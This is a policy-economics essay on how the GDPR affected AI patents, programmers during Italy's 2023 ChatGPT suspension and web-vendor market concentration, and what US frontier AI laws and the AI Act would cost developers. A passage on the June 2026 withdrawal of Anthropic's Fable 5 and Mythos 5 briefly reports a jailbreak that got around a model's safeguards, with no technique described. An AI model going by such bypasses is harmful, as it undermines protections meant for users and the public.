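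Frey and colleagues also report that the GDPR appears to have reduced the total number of AI patents in the EU. This finding is less certain, because a European slump could have caused the drop.

People can disagree about whether the shift is a loss. Legislators wanted firms to use less personal data, and a method that achieves the same result with less of it is an improvement. But AI developers worldwide were moving towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s, so European firms were moving in the opposite direction from most of the field. The patent data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how the GDPR affected Europe's ability to build large language models.

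*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Karl Rydfors at Lund University, compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021. It found no statistically significant change in the number of patents and no shift towards AI that needs less data. But it covered only five countries, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Israel is also a poor comparison because its privacy law is so similar to the GDPR, which is why Yoon and his co-authors left it out.

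Tomić and Dragičević found that EU applicants filed 98% more core AI patent applications at the European Patent Office in 2021 than their 2016–20 average, and American applicants filed 79% more. They present this as a test of the AI Act, although it was only a proposal in 2021. The figures show that AI patenting in Europe grew quickly while the GDPR was in force, but they don't isolate the GDPR's effect, because the 2016–20 average includes years before and after it began to apply in May 2018.

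They also looked for a brain drain by comparing where AI inventors live with where the applicants for their patents are based. EU applicants used more inventions from the US than American applicants used from the EU in every year from 2018 to 2022, although the difference fell from 47 patents to 22. This doesn't rule out a brain drain, because the comparison can't detect inventors who move abroad and join a company there. A French engineer who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor with an American employer.

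### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT. The authority said, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. Italians lost access the next day and got it back on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices and controls.

The suspension was a useful natural experiment because it was sudden and affected only one country. Economists measured its effects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and where each public action has a time stamp. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published their first results before the ban had even ended. They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and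 Raschky, 2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, then studied a longer period:

| Paper | Programmers | Comparison countries | Period studied after the ban began | Result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Five working days | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No significant change in overall output |
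| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks, four of them after access returned | Output fell by 6.4% during the ban |

The 50% figure is the most dramatic and the least reliable. Few programmers publish a release, or finished version of a program, on any given day. The chance of doing so fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%, and only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block, and found more Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country.

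In their 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian programmers resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise.

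Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite, that beginners' output gained the most from having ChatGPT. They argue that four days is too short a period, since programmers plan, write and test software over weeks. That is fair, but a longer period also includes more unrelated events. Italy had a public holiday on 25 April that France didn't, and one day is about 5% of the working days in the ban, so part of the 6.4% may have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

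All three estimates probably understate what programmers would lose without any AI tools. Some Italians used VPNs, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, was still available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard as an alternative, but Google didn't launch it in the EU until July.

The estimates are even weaker evidence of what a permanent duty on developers would cost. Firms usually have years to prepare for a new law, while Italian programmers lost a tool overnight. The economists also measured losses to ChatGPT's users, and none of the three papers estimates what OpenAI spent on the notices and controls the authority demanded. The users' losses don't indicate that amount, because OpenAI could have spent €1 million whether the ban cost Italian businesses €100 million or nothing.

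The ban is better evidence about withdrawing a product that people already use than about blocking one before its release. Regulators can order a withdrawal under the GDPR, and they could do so under an AI law that let them recall a model. A power to block a model before its release, which American senators discussed in September 2026, wouldn't interrupt anyone's work in the same way. Programmers rely on AI far more now than they did in April 2023, so a similar ban today would probably do more damage.

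### How data law reaches a model

*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2024), by cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, economist William Lehr and lawyer Christopher Yoo, explains why the GDPR and general-purpose AI fit together badly. Much of the argument is about the GDPR's six lawful bases for processing personal data.

Three of the GDPR's six lawful bases for using personal data (legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks) hardly ever apply to training a commercial chatbot. Consent and contract both need the person's agreement, and a developer that automatically copies, or scrapes, a billion web pages can't ask everyone whose name appears on them. That leaves the developer's legitimate interests. Wolff and her co-authors think this basis fails too, because the people on those pages have no relationship with the developer and mostly didn't expect it to use their data this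 way. If they are right, there is no lawful basis for training on scraped personal data from Europe.

Three other requirements add to the problem:

- **Purpose.** A firm must say what it will use personal data for when it collects them. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the uses.
- **Minimisation.** A firm must collect no more data than it needs, but language models generally improve with more data.
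- **Deletion.** A shop can delete a customer's row from its database. A trained model has no such row, because training spreads the influence of each page across billions of numbers. Wolff and her co-authors say the developer would have to remove that influence from the model or delete the model altogether.

A developer can reduce these risks by licensing data, removing names before training, using artificial data or choosing methods that need fewer examples. These choices could plausibly explain the shift that Frey and colleagues found in AI patents.

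Regulators have been more lenient than Wolff and colleagues expected. The Italian authority let ChatGPT return after four weeks even though, as Wolff and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI's changes didn't seem to resolve all of its concerns. The UK kept much the same law after leaving the EU, and according to *AI at Risk in the EU*, it quickly decided that Meta could rely on legitimate interests to train a model on its users' public data. In the EU, the board of national regulators took months to issue an opinion, which each national authority still had to interpret.

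So two places with nearly the same law treated the same company quite differently. At least part of the GDPR's burden on AI developers therefore comes from slow and divided enforcement, which the EU could improve without reducing Europeans' rights. The GDPR's text alone is also not enough to predict its effects on AI.

### Which lessons rest on evidence?

Wolff and her co-authors draw several lessons for AI policy from the GDPR and from the drafting of the AI Act. They call some of these opinions and hypotheses, and only some of them rest on data:

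| Lesson | What it rests on | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can hardly train general-purpose AI on European personal data and comply with the GDPR | Legal reasoning | Overstated, since regulators have allowed some of this training |
| Regulators enforce familiar rules before new ones | Data on fines up to May 2020 | Some support, but from only two years |
| Breaches of the GDPR are easier to prove than breaches of the AI Act, so the Act may become mostly symbolic | Legal reasoning about a draft | Untested |
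| Complying with the GDPR costs firms several times as much as the fines | The authors' own judgement | Plausible, but they give no estimate |
| One popular product can quickly change a draft law | The record of negotiations on the AI Act | Well supported for this law |

The evidence on fines comes from an earlier study by Wolff and Nicole Atallah. They found that many of the largest early fines were for data breaches, which regulators could already punish under the 1995 directive. Regulators have since moved on to other violations. In May 2023, for example, they fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the US. But the old directive also restricted such transfers, so even this fine partly fits the lesson.

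Their point about proof is legal reasoning, but it is useful for designing AI rules. To prove a breach of the GDPR, a regulator has to show that a developer used personal data without a lawful basis. The 2023 draft of the AI Act required developers to reduce a model's risks "appropriately". To prove a breach of that requirement, the regulator has to know what would have been appropriate, and it may have less expertise than the developer. By the same reasoning, a frontier rule that requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident within 15 days should be fairly easy to enforce, but one that requires the plan to be good enough will be much harder to enforce.

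### Data rules and testing rules

The patent studies are most relevant to laws that restrict what data developers can use. If the EU or an American state tightened such restrictions, some developers would probably switch to methods that need less personal data. Total AI innovation might also fall, but none of the studies gives a reliable estimate of how much.

A duty to test a finished model doesn't take away training data, as the GDPR can. If a developer trains a model on ten trillion words, the GDPR may force it to remove some of them or leave it unsure whether it can use them. Testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon takes staff time and computing power, and may cause a few weeks of delay. These burdens don't depend on how much personal data went into the model. A duty to report serious incidents requires little beyond monitoring until an incident happens.

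The GDPR's duties to assess risky uses of data and to report breaches are more similar to AI safety tests and incident reports than its restrictions on using data are. Knowing the cost of those two duties would give economists a better starting point for estimating what the tests and reports would cost. But the duties took effect on the same day as the restrictions, so the patent studies measure the combined effect of them all. American states passed breach notification laws long before most of them had general privacy laws, so economists could use the breach notification laws to estimate the cost of a reporting duty by itself.

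## Do the costs of a broad privacy law predict the costs of narrow frontier rules?

Two laws can require similar paperwork and still affect an economy very differently if one applies to nearly every firm and the other to about ten. The table compares the GDPR with the AI Act's two main sets of duties and the two American frontier laws. The American entries are based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The numbers of firms are rough estimates.

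| Rules | Who must comply | Threshold | Firms covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data of people in the EU | None | Millions | Have a lawful basis, keep records, assess risky uses, answer people's requests, report data breaches within 72 hours | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Depends on the system's use, not the firm's size | Tens of thousands | Providers manage risks, test and document; deployers oversee the system and keep logs | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower) |
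| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | 10 to 20 | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Over 10^26 operations; "large" also means over $500 million in annual revenue | 5 to 10 large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each model, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
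| RAISE Act | The same | The same | 5 to 10 large ones | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state and pay fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

"Operations" are the individual calculations that computers perform to train a model, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue condition, so it covers more developers.

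The estimate for the high-risk rules starts from the Commission's figure of 222,750 European firms that have at least ten employees and use AI. If 15% of them had a high-risk system, the rules would reach about 33,000 firms, plus some smaller ones. The 15% is only a guide, because it comes from an estimate that 85% of AI systems, rather than firms, face no requirements, and one firm may use several systems.

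The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names eight frontier developers, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other five include Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list leaves out xAI, and some companies on it may not have passed the American threshold. New York should soon have an official count, because large developers will have to register there once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

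### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns $500 million a year or less has only light duties under either law. It must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The fines in the table apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the Californian reports are public, whereas the AI Act requires similar disclosures to regulators.

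A large developer must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it reduces the risks, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

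Both legislatures left developers to decide what level of safety their frameworks have to reach, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own standards. So the developer partly chooses its own compliance cost. The GDPR, by contrast, requires firms to have a lawful basis for using data. Letting developers set their own standards also limits what the frontier laws can achieve, because a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

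Legislators also removed some duplication. Developers can put the required facts in the "system card" they usually already publish with a model, and New York's new office may accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule.

New York is stricter about registration. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement listing its main owners and pay its share of the office's costs. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 cut that maximum from $10 million, and reduced the maximum for later violations from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

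### The same duty on a small firm and a large one

Suppose complying with a rule costs €100,000 a year. For a firm with €2 million in revenue, that is 5% of revenue and could be more than its profit. Now suppose a frontier law costs a developer $5 million, roughly fifty times as much. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost an estimated $490 million to train, so the law would add about 1% to that cost.

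The cost is even smaller relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and $5 million is 0.03% of that. The law would have to cost Anthropic $850 million a quarter to take the same 5% share of revenue that the small firm pays.

The total cost also depends on how many firms a law covers. If 10,000 firms each spend €100,000 on the high-risk rules, the total is €1 billion. If eight developers each spend $5 million on a frontier law, the total is $40 million. Even if the cost per developer were ten times higher, the frontier law would cost less in total.

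The GDPR evidence is a better guide to the high-risk rules than to frontier rules. The high-risk rules apply to many of the same firms as the GDPR, including small ones with no compliance department, and they require similar work, such as keeping records and assessing risks. The studies also found that most of the harm fell on small firms, with little sign of harm to the largest. If those results apply to frontier developers at all, frontier rules would probably do them little harm.

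Even for the high-risk rules, the GDPR evidence is a better guide to which firms will struggle than to how much they will lose. For a firm with sales of €2 million, the maximum GDPR fine is €20 million, ten times its sales. The maximum under the high-risk rules is 3% of its sales, or €60,000. Regulators rarely fine small firms close to the GDPR maximum, but if fear of ruinous fines drove some of the overcompliance that Martin and von Grafenstein describe, the AI Act should cause less of it. A start-up can also avoid the high-risk rules by not building the products they cover, such as recruitment tools, while hardly any firm can avoid handling personal data.

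Other differences could make the AI Act costlier than the GDPR. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it, and some need an outside body to certify it. The GDPR has no such general requirement. The average cost across all firms could therefore be low even if the cost is very high for a company that makes only high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting tools.

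### Delay, disclosure and liability

The arithmetic so far covers only what a developer spends on compliance. Opponents of frontier rules can reply that a rich developer's main costs come from releasing a product late, revealing too much about it or facing lawsuits.

Delay can cost far more than paperwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary federal review, created by a June 2026 executive order, that gives the government 30 days to examine a new model before wider release. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10% at a company as large as Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. A 30-day delay would cost it about $550 million in sales, more than 100 times the $5 million compliance budget. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company would also spend less on computing power to serve customers.

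SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require any such wait. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. An unfinished risk assessment could still delay a launch, but only because the developer has promised in its own framework to finish it first.

The GDPR delayed AI products from large companies, such as Google's Bard. These delays are better evidence about frontier rules than counts of apps and start-ups, because they happened even to companies with plenty of lawyers. They are most useful for predicting the effects of rules that let a regulator object to a release, as the Senate plan would.

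Disclosure can cost a developer money if rivals learn from it. A risk assessment might reveal what a model can do or how its safeguards work. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. This protects most of what a rival would want, although rivals can still tell from a heavily redacted report that the developer found something it wanted to keep secret.

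The direct fines are small relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim might use a developer's broken promises as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. The risk of such a lawsuit could matter more to a developer than the fine, and would give it a reason to promise less.

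### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Government action can cause a developer large losses even if it has broken no frontier safety law, as happened in the US in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic widely released Fable 5, a limited version of the more capable Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

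Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Anthropic said the government hadn't specified the national security concerns behind the order. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), reporters traced the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had revealed. David Sacks, a Trump ally, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. So the withdrawal may have had some safety benefit,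 which an estimate of lost sales would leave out.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much revenue Anthropic lost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which implies about $11.7 billion from April to June. At that average rate, Anthropic would have earned roughly $2.4 billion over the 19 days of the withdrawal. If the two models would have added 5% to 20% to that revenue, Anthropic lost about $120 million to $490 million. Both percentages are guesses, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

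Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is poor evidence of the damage, because access returned on the quarter's first day. Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slowdown, including strong competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's other models and their concerns about how Fable handled their data.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the effect on Anthropic's market value instead. Its central forecast for Anthropic's value 90 days after going public rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, for reasons FutureSearch considered unrelated to the ban. The lower end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order.

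The $123 billion drop was in the lower end of the forecast range, where there was only a one in ten chance of a worse outcome. The central forecast changed much less, so the drop does not measure the cost of the ban. The lasting harm seems to have been modest. FutureSearch had feared a long delay to Anthropic's share sale, but Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the date in FutureSearch's central forecast.

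Investors now know that the government can switch off a developer's best product. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of similar actions in future and of "significant reputational harm". The company also warned of "material revenue losses", but that was about separate events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk.

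A compliance budget would leave out this risk, which can easily exceed everything else in the budget. If a developer expects a one-in-20 chance each year of an order that costs $500 million, the expected loss is $25 million a year, five times the $5 million in the earlier illustration. The developer may also change its plans to avoid an order. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the government's approach had a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model for fear of losing billions. Linthicum was speculating, and he was wrong in also expecting Anthropic and the government to settle within 48 hours.

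OpenAI had planned a general launch for its next release, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a wider release. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these events amount to a licensing system, even though the June executive order explicitly disclaims one. In July, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had called the order's review provision "conspicuously hands-off". The order's text was therefore a poor guide to its effects, partly because the government already had a much stronger power under another law.

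In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), also in Lawfare, pointed out that the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the government's case-by-case interventions as a source of major uncertainty. The managers in the GDPR interviews found that working out what a rule requires can cost more than following it. Working out the requirements is even harder when the rule is unpublished.

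Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the withdrawal as proof that a rule aimed at one company can be very expensive. But the government acted under export control law, so Congress wouldn't have prevented the withdrawal by rejecting frontier rules or blocking SB 53. A clear statute might even have reduced the cost, for example by requiring the government to explain the problem and give the developer time to fix it. In AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Conner also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

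The AI Act already gives the Commission formal power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk. The closest GDPR precedent is Italy's suspension of ChatGPT.

### When more developers cross the threshold

A law that covers ten developers today may cover many more later, even if its text doesn't change. If training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $17 million after five years, which hundreds of companies could afford.

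The revenue condition in California and New York would protect most of the newcomers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to publish the basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The AI Act has no such condition for systemic-risk models, so its duties could apply to small developers sooner, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the computing threshold.

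Regulators and legislators could also widen the rules on purpose. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. Some duties could therefore grow without new legislation.

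These possibilities are a reason to check the thresholds regularly, but they don't make the laws expensive now. If a state lowered the revenue limit to $5 million, the GDPR evidence about small firms would become much more relevant to its frontier law.

### Customers and open models

Developers can also pass costs on to companies the law doesn't cover, but the higher prices are unlikely to matter much. If Anthropic added a $5 million annual cost to its customers' bills, a company that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay about $74 more a year.

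New conditions on using a model could cost customers far more. After the June order, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. If 10,000 customers each spent $5,000 on such controls, the total would be $50 million. An order to one developer would then impose costs on thousands of ordinary firms, much as the GDPR did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no comparable duty on customers.

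A start-up that spends $1,000 adapting a very large open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is probably exempt from both state laws. Both define a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Each law also counts the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, and that clause might seem to cover the start-up if read alone.

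The company that released the open model has to publish the same reports as a company that keeps its model private, because publishing the weights counts as deploying the model. It can do this fairly easily, but reporting incidents is harder because it can't see what people do with their copies. Legislators partly allowed for this when they set the reporting deadlines. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and in New York, from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. An open-weight developer therefore doesn't break the law by failing to report something it couldn't have known about.

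But it couldn't obey an order to withdraw the model. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because customers reached it through systems that Anthropic controlled. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If a law punished developers for failing to recall a dangerous model, an open-weight developer's safest choice would be not to publish the weights. Start-ups would then lose the free models they build on, as the AI Alliance warned about New York's original bill.

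## Would AI rules concentrate markets as the GDPR did?

Vance warned that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents, while supporters of frontier rules reply that those rules bind only the incumbents. The GDPR provides some evidence, because economists could watch one market change almost overnight. Most websites show ads and count visitors with code from outside vendors such as Google. Each visitor's browser contacts the vendors' servers, so anyone who loads the page with the right software can list the site's vendors.

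### What happened to Google's share

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned the home pages of 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018. They used a connection that appeared to be in France to see what the sites showed to people the GDPR protects. One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4.

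They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 1,000 (10 × 10²), and a monopoly gives 10,000 (100²). American regulators at the time considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500. The economists couldn't see what websites paid, so they counted a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

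In that first week the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both numbers are very low, partly because the economists counted Google's analytics, advertising and other products as separate vendors. Google's products together had 28.8% of all links before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later. Counting Google as one firm would give an index of roughly 860 before and 1,050 after, a rise of about a fifth.

Google's market share rose after the GDPR even though it lost customers, because smaller vendors lost proportionally more. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% of the sites to 72%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped only one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

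*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. It followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted Google as one firm. The concentration index rose 1.7%, from 951 to 967, and Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Google's share rose by 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 in video players.

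Both the 17% and the 1.7% are correct, but the 17% is a better estimate for European visitors. Peukert and colleagues used data collected from computers in California, and most of their sites had no legal duty to change what American visitors saw. Their year of earlier data did let them allow for existing trends, while Johnson and his co-authors had only one scan from before the deadline and no comparison group. But three quarters of the fall in vendors came within days of the deadline, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

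### How long it lasted

By December 2018 the index for all vendors was back where it started. Advertising was the main exception, with an index that had jumped by 25% in the first week and was still 6% above its starting level at the end of the year.

Weak enforcement may explain why the effect faded. Johnson and colleagues examined two later periods when pressure on websites rose again. In autumn 2020 the online advertising industry revised its system for recording consent, and over about three months vendor use fell by 7% while the index rose by 15%. In spring 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, began enforcing its cookie rules, and within four weeks vendor use fell by 3.6% and the index rose by 6%. Other events could have contributed, but small vendors lost market share in both periods, as they had when the GDPR took effect.

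Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, disagree that the law favoured large vendors. They compared 294 EU and non-EU publishers until December 2019. The EU sites ended up with about four fewer trackers each than expected, and 2.4 of those four came from providers with large market shares. The researchers conclude that the GDPR didn't necessarily increase concentration.

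Their comparison group is a poor match. Non-EU sites went from an average of 9.3 trackers to 19.4, while EU sites went from 16.6 to 22.8. The researchers assume that without the GDPR, EU sites would have added as many trackers as non-EU sites did, about ten. If EU tracker counts had instead grown at the same rate as non-EU counts, they would have reached 35, and the law would have reduced them by 12 rather than four. The split between large and small providers could change too. The researchers also counted trackers by provider size, and their main analysis doesn't calculate a concentration index.

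Still, they found no sign of a lasting gain for large providers, which fits the fading that Johnson's team observed. A recent review of web tracking, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), says only that the GDPR "may have inadvertently increased" concentration. There is good evidence that concentration rose in the short term, and for longer in advertising, but poor evidence that it rose permanently across the whole market. None of these studies measured prices, so they can't show whether websites or advertisers paid more.

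### Why websites kept the large vendors

The economists' explanation has four steps:

1. A website shares the legal risk of its vendors. Under the GDPR it can be jointly responsible for what a vendor does with visitors' data, and visitors can sue the website for the vendor's violation.
2. The website can't easily check what 15 vendors do with the data, so it drops some of them.
3. It keeps the large ones, which have more lawyers and often a better product.
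4. Firms that deal directly with the public obtain consent more easily. Most internet users have used a Google service, so Google can ask them once and cover many products. An advertising firm that nobody has heard of can't.

In the first week under the GDPR, concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 6% among other vendors. This difference is some evidence that legal risk caused the increase, since the GDPR applies only to personal data.

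The third step combines two motives that the data can't fully separate. Product quality seems to have mattered a lot, since websites kept Google and Facebook in 2018 even though neither had joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent, and so both were harder to use lawfully. But websites didn't always keep the market leader. Taboola led the small market for "native" ads, which imitate the articles around them, yet when a site dropped either Taboola or a rival, it kept Taboola in only five of 23 cases.

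Evidence from this market gives the fourth step little support. The index rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one. Websites rarely listed their vendors when asking for consent, so visitors had little chance to reject unfamiliar ones. Consent may still give large websites an advantage over small ones. Johnson's 2023 review mentions indirect evidence that smaller sites obtain consent less often.

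### Frontier developers

Most of these steps have no counterpart in the American frontier laws. If Anthropic breaks its own safety framework, California can fine Anthropic but not the companies that use its models. Those companies therefore have no legal reason to drop a small developer and keep a large one. Developers also don't need their users' consent to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

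The cost of computing has already concentrated frontier development, so a law requiring safety frameworks would have few new entrants to deter. A start-up that can't raise hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run won't enter the market with or without such a law, and most of the law's duties wouldn't apply to it anyway.

But in a market this small, losing even one developer would matter. Five developers with hypothetical market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% would give an index of 2,250. If the smallest left and the others divided its customers in proportion to their size, the index would rise by about 400 points to about 2,650, compared with a rise of 25 points in the web study. A $5 million compliance bill is unlikely to drive out a developer with over $500 million in revenue, but a rule that delayed its only new model by six months might.

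A power to withdraw models would give customers a reason to consider legal risk when choosing a developer, but they wouldn't necessarily choose the largest. The government's June order took away a leading developer's best models, and a customer who remembers that might buy from two developers instead of one, which would spread sales more widely.

Frontier AI rules could concentrate the market most easily by making developers liable for what their customers do. Just as the GDPR gave websites a reason to drop small vendors, this liability would give developers a reason to avoid small customers, who are less able to prove that they use a model safely. Some open-weight developers would stop releasing weights because they can't choose who uses them. Small firms that build on free models would then have to buy from a few closed developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't create this kind of liability,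 but a future law could.

### Hospitals, banks and employers

The mechanism fits the AI Act's high-risk rules much better. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool has legal duties of its own, but it can't inspect the supplier's training data. A cautious personnel manager may therefore choose a large software company with a compliance department over a start-up, even if the large company's tool is worse. Hospitals and banks could do the same.

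The shift would probably be slower than it was on the web and harder to reverse. A website can delete a vendor's code in minutes and put it back a month later. An employer probably has one CV-sorting tool and a contract that lasts years, so small suppliers would lose customers gradually, as contracts came up for renewal. Even on the web, where switching is easy, websites had restored only a third of the vendor connections they had dropped by the end of 2018. Vendor use recovered mainly because sites added vendors they hadn't used before. A small supplier that loses a hospital's business in 2028 may not get it back when the hospital becomes less worried about the rules.

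The AI Act could also give buyers less reason to favour large suppliers, because the supplier of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Buyers can then rely on a start-up's documents instead of judging it by its size. The GDPR also allows certification, but Decarolis and Firullo report that firms make little use of it. They propose a simpler scheme for low-risk businesses, so that customers could trust a certified supplier without checking it themselves. Whether the AI Act does better will depend on its technical standards being ready in time and on small suppliers being able to afford to follow them.

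Whether AI rules concentrate markets will also depend on who writes the standards. Large companies can spare engineers to sit on a committee for years, which start-ups usually can't do. The resulting standards can favour a large company even if it acts in good faith. For example, its engineers might propose the test they use on their own product, which requires records from a million past job applications. A newer supplier without those records would fail. Google joined the advertising industry's consent system with the revised version of 2020, and concentration rose as websites adopted that version. But any change that made websites review their vendors could have had the same effect, so this doesn't show that Google shaped the system to its advantage.

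New rules also create business for new companies. According to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), fewer than 20 firms offered tools for managing website consent before the GDPR. The early leader, Iubenda, quickly lost market share to newcomers, including OneTrust, which had 28% of the world market by December 2023. Google entered only in 2020 but was already second, with 16%. Software for documenting and testing high-risk AI could develop the same way, with start-ups building the market and large companies entering later.

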